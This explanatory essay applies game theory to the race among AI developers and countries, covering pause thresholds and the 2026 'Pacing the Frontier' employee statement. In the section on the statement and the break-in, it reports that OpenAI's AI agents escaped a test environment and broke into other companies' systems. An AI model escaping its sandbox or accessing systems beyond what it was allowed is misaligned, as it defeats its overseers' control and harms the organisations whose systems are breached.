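A developer does best by doing whatever its rival does. If the developer thinks the rival will build with probability *p*, refraining is worth −10*p* and building is worth −6*p* − (1 − *p*), or −1 − 5*p*. Building is better when *p* is more than 0.2. Two developers who each think the other will probably build will therefore both build, lose 6 units on average and see their expectations confirmed. If each had expected the other to refrain, both would have refrained and lost nothing.

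For other values of *d*, building is better when *p* exceeds 2 − 0.9/*d*:

| Chance of disaster if anyone builds | When building is the better choice |
|---|---|
| 40% | Always |
| 50% | If the rival is more than 20% likely to build |
| 60% | If the rival is more than 50% likely to build |
| 75% | If the rival is more than 80% likely to build |
| 95% | Never |

Fatalism can make itself true only between 45% and 90%. Below 45%, a developer should build even if it is sure that its rival won't. The fatalist is then right about what developers will do if each decides alone, and more optimism would change nothing. Both developers would still prefer that neither builds, so an enforceable agreement could help. Above 90%, building is a mistake even if the rival builds. Grace compares this to eating sand, which almost everyone avoids without a treaty.

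If the chance of disaster is 5–10%, as in the survey Grace cites, developers in this game should build. But the game treats human extinction as no worse than losing to a rival. If disaster instead counts as a loss of 100 units and everything else stays the same, the lower limit falls from 45% to about 8%. At a 10% chance of disaster, each developer should again build only if it thinks its rival is more than 20% likely to build.

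Grace stresses that she made the numbers up. The players are developers, so safety researchers affect the outcome only if they change what developers believe. Suppose *d* is 0.5 and a developer thinks its rival is 15% likely to build. If experts who call the race inevitable persuade it that the chance is 25%, it will start building. A second developer that already puts the chance at 90% will build whatever the experts say. In 2026 the leading companies could all see that their rivals were building, so most were probably like the second developer. Greater optimism among safety researchers would not have changed that without some evidence that a rival was ready to stop.

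Developers also learn about the danger from safety researchers. If a researcher's warnings raise a developer's estimate of *d* from 50% to 60%, the developer will refrain from building unless its rival is more than 50% likely to build. But if she also persuades the developer that nobody can stop the race, it may build anyway. Her warnings are more likely to encourage restraint if she leaves out that prediction.

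Grace built a more elaborate model in which racing can be a mistake even when the rival is certain to race. In one example, AI built without safety work has a 7% chance of causing doom and another 7% chance of permanently locking in mediocre values. Each player divides its effort between speed and safety, and 50% of the value of its safety work carries over to its rival. The rival puts everything into speed. A player who does the same has an even chance of winning, while one who puts everything into safety is sure to lose. Grace finds that safety is still the better choice, because it gets the winner halfway to being safe. The result depends on the rival using the other side's research. The 50% figure is invented, like the others, and a company hurrying to stay ahead may use much less of it.

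### Trust, influence and the cost of disaster

Askell and her co-authors, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, list five things that make rivals more likely to cooperate: trust in each other, a large shared gain from cooperation, a small loss for anyone who cooperates alone, a small gain from exploiting a cooperative rival, and a large shared loss if nobody cooperates. In Grace's game at *d* = 0.5, a developer needs to be at least 80% sure that its rival will refrain before refraining makes sense. If a developer that refrained alone lost 7 units instead of 10, 50% would be enough.

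Changing the incentives may be easier than changing what rivals believe about each other. Merton doubted that telling people the truth would cure a false belief. American bank runs became much rarer after the government began insuring deposits in 1934, because an insured depositor has little to lose if everyone else panics. A law that stopped rivals from taking a company's customers during a safety delay would be a rough equivalent for AI developers.

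Askell and colleagues also argue that trust can grow or shrink in a cycle, because each company's openness gives the others a reason to cooperate. They say that drug companies also profit from being first, but don't neglect safety to the point where their products are barely worth selling, because regulation, lawsuits and customers make it expensive to sell unsafe drugs. A fatalist could agree and point out that no regulator oversees the United States and China. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that trust is also harder to build if nobody can tell whether a company is keeping its word.

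Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum apply similar reasoning to countries. They start from the usual argument for racing, that each country does better by racing whatever the other does. They then reduce the value of both countries racing, because racing makes catastrophe more likely. If AI advances twice as fast, for example, researchers have half as long to use each generation of models for safety work before a stronger one replaces it. They also reduce the value of winning, because a rival could steal the leading model or sabotage the project. A country then gets 3 units of value if neither races or if it races alone, 1 if both race, and 0 if only its rival races.

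They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But with these numbers, racing is never worse than holding back, and it is better if there is any chance the rival will race. Their argument therefore also depends on a country's choice influencing its rival's. Suppose the rival races with probability *r* if the country races, and with probability *s* if it doesn't. Racing is worth 3 − 2*r* and holding back is worth 3 − 3*s*, so holding back is better when *s* is less than two-thirds of *r*. For example, if the rival is 90% likely to join a race, a country should hold back only if doing so would lower that probability below 60%.

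Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that when a country races, it persuades its rival that mutual restraint is impossible, so they warn that the case for racing could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. In support, they argued in 2025 that no real race to AGI had begun, since governments invested little in frontier AI and researchers still moved between countries. The history of the hydrogen bomb is a reason not to overestimate a country's influence on its rival, because Soviet physicists were working on one before the American debate began. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race.

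Roussel and colleagues, who include Dung, ask how bad a loss of control over superintelligence would have to be before two countries chose to pause. In their model, racing brings a 15% risk that the winner loses control, and pausing removes that risk. They measure the cost of losing control in multiples of the value of winning safely. For two equally capable countries in a winner-takes-all contest, with little uncertainty about what it takes to win, their formulas give these results:

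- If the cost is below about 1.6, both countries race.
- If it is between 1.6 and 8.9, each country races if it expects the other to race and pauses if it expects a pause.
- If it is above 8.9, each country pauses whatever the other does.

Expectations matter only in the middle range, much as in Grace's game. If the loser of a safe race still gets 30% of the prize, that range falls to between 0.8 and 5.9. A country that is far ahead can pause without much risk of losing its lead, but the one behind may take the opportunity to race.

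A government that believed the risk of human extinction was 15% would surely put the cost above 8.9. If governments race anyway, it is most likely because they don't believe the risk is that high. Changing their beliefs about the danger could then matter more than changing their beliefs about each other.

The model assumes that a pause removes all the risk, which makes pausing look better than it is. It also ends when one country succeeds, although the loser might go on to build an unsafe system of its own. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that more countries would probably make a pause harder, and that politicians think about the next election as well as the national interest. Two of them work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe.

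### What AI company employees told each other

On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They partly agreed with the fatalists, writing that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally. But they thought coordinated restraint might be possible if someone built the tools for it. Leo Gao of OpenAI commented that no actor was willing to stop alone and that people had to coordinate to survive. Ilya Sutskever, chief executive of the AI company Safe Superintelligence, thought the effort would work only if it was international and could make things worse if done badly.

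People who write this are not in a self-fulfilling prophecy by Biggs's test. They know that each company continues partly because the others do, just as drivers know that each of them keeps left because the others do. They need some assurance that the other companies will stop too.

John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. A worried engineer at Google might have guessed that people at OpenAI were worried too, but now she could read their names and know that they had read hers. Askell and colleagues considered such knowledge critical for starting cooperation. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Risk* had the same purpose, but it concerned the size of the danger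 and didn't mention slowing down.

The signatures showed that the chief scientists of rival companies would publicly support the same request, but not what share of employees agreed or how many wanted a slowdown. Peter Wildeford, who works on AI policy and had talked to many signatories, told Nolan that they wanted the option of a pause rather than a pause itself. In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, O'Callahan (2026) wrote that he had signed simply because he agreed, and that he believed everyone he knew on the list was sincere. He rejected the suspicion that signatories were seeking favourable regulation or advertising their products.

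If many employees had stayed silent only because they thought they were alone, the first list of names might have led many more to sign. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported 1,134 signatures on the first day. By 19 September there were 1,386, so about 82% of those people had signed by the end of launch day. This slow growth gives little sign of a large group waiting for others to go first, but it doesn't prove that there was no hidden support, because the organisers may already have reached most of the people who were willing. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list from launch day, includes 267 anonymous signatures, almost a quarter of the total, so some employees were apparently still cautious about being seen to agree.

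Employees also took less of a risk by signing than they would have by opposing their chief executives. Amodei signed the statement, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, according to Axios. The statement is therefore better evidence of what companies would allow their staff to say than of what staff would do against the companies' wishes.

### The statement and the break-in

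A week before the statement, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into other companies' systems, including Hugging Face's. The statement and this revelation could both explain what happened next, and so could earlier events. In April, Anthropic had disclosed that an unreleased model could find security flaws that people had missed for almost twenty years. On 4 June, it called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development. The Trump administration had also begun restricting the release of frontier models before July, and Anthropic had to suspend two of its models for several weeks. So the government was willing to delay a product before any employee asked for help with a slowdown.

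Altman said the break-in was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it had forced OpenAI to pause its own training. He later told a podcast that developers might have to control the pace of AI to give society time to adapt. Mowshowitz thought the case for the statement had been just as good before anyone knew about the break-in, but chief executives can remain unpersuaded by a good case for years.

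Members of Congress also seem to have had the incidents in mind. In mid-September, representatives of both parties urged Congress to respond to "these warning shots before true catastrophes occur", according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* (2026). *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) had described a largely confidential government process in August that could influence how companies develop advanced AI. The process became public only ten days after the statement, so officials had probably begun planning it earlier.

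One way to separate the causes is to look at what people asked for. The break-in is enough to explain demands for tighter security and better testing, but it doesn't obviously lead to calls for international tools to slow AI research. The statement probably did more to spread that idea, although Anthropic had proposed something similar in June. Signature dates would also help, because if most people signed before 21 July, the break-in can't have persuaded them. However, the published totals begin on launch day.

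Governments at first rejected calls to slow down. In September Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk called for a slower pace, and Trump refused, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". China's Foreign Ministry also dismissed the calls, as TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* reports. Both governments were answering the company heads, so their replies are weak evidence of how they would respond to the employees' statement. Amodei had also written that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world, and Chinese officials who read that could reasonably have seen his proposal as a plan to keep America ahead. Trump and Xi still agreed on "joint guardrails" two months later, but neither government has said why it changed its mind.

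### A promise that binds only if others join

Under a 2026 proposal, researchers at frontier developers would pledge to stop work on making AI more capable for a fixed number of months if enough colleagues across the industry made the same pledge. They could take leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety research. A website would show how many people had pledged at each company without naming the companies. The idea came partly from the biologists who gave up their plans for mirror life. The proposed first step was a survey of what would persuade researchers to join.

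A conditional promise removes the main danger of refraining, which is doing so alone. In Grace's game at *d* = 0.5, suppose each developer can promise to refrain if and only if the other makes the same promise. If both promise, both get 0. If either declines, both build and get −6. A developer loses nothing by promising, because it never ends up with the −10 that comes from refraining alone. This holds even if the chance of disaster is 40%, when building would otherwise always be the better choice. But the promise works only if each developer can see whether the other is keeping it and react in time if it isn't.

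Employees would still take personal risks. A company could dismiss those who walked out, and a foreign researcher on an American work visa who loses her job generally has 60 days to find another sponsor. Researchers in China could also get into trouble with the government. The organisers would have to check that everyone who pledged worked at a frontier developer, without creating a list that an employer could find.

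A walkout might not slow AI much either. One reader estimated that less careful companies were only two to five months behind the leaders, so a year's pause would need staff at those companies to join too. The reader also wondered whether progress now depends more on computing power than on researchers. The proposer thought companies still needed their researchers but might not for much longer, since AI is taking over more of the work. If so, the pledge would have its greatest effect soon, before most researchers are ready to sign it.

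The proposer expected some benefit even if too few people joined, because the failure would show governments that they could not rely on the industry to restrain itself. But it would also show every researcher that her colleagues were unwilling to act. If the target was 600 and the public count stopped at 40, undecided people might well become fatalists about the race. The organisers could reduce this risk by keeping the count secret until it passed a minimum, such as 300.
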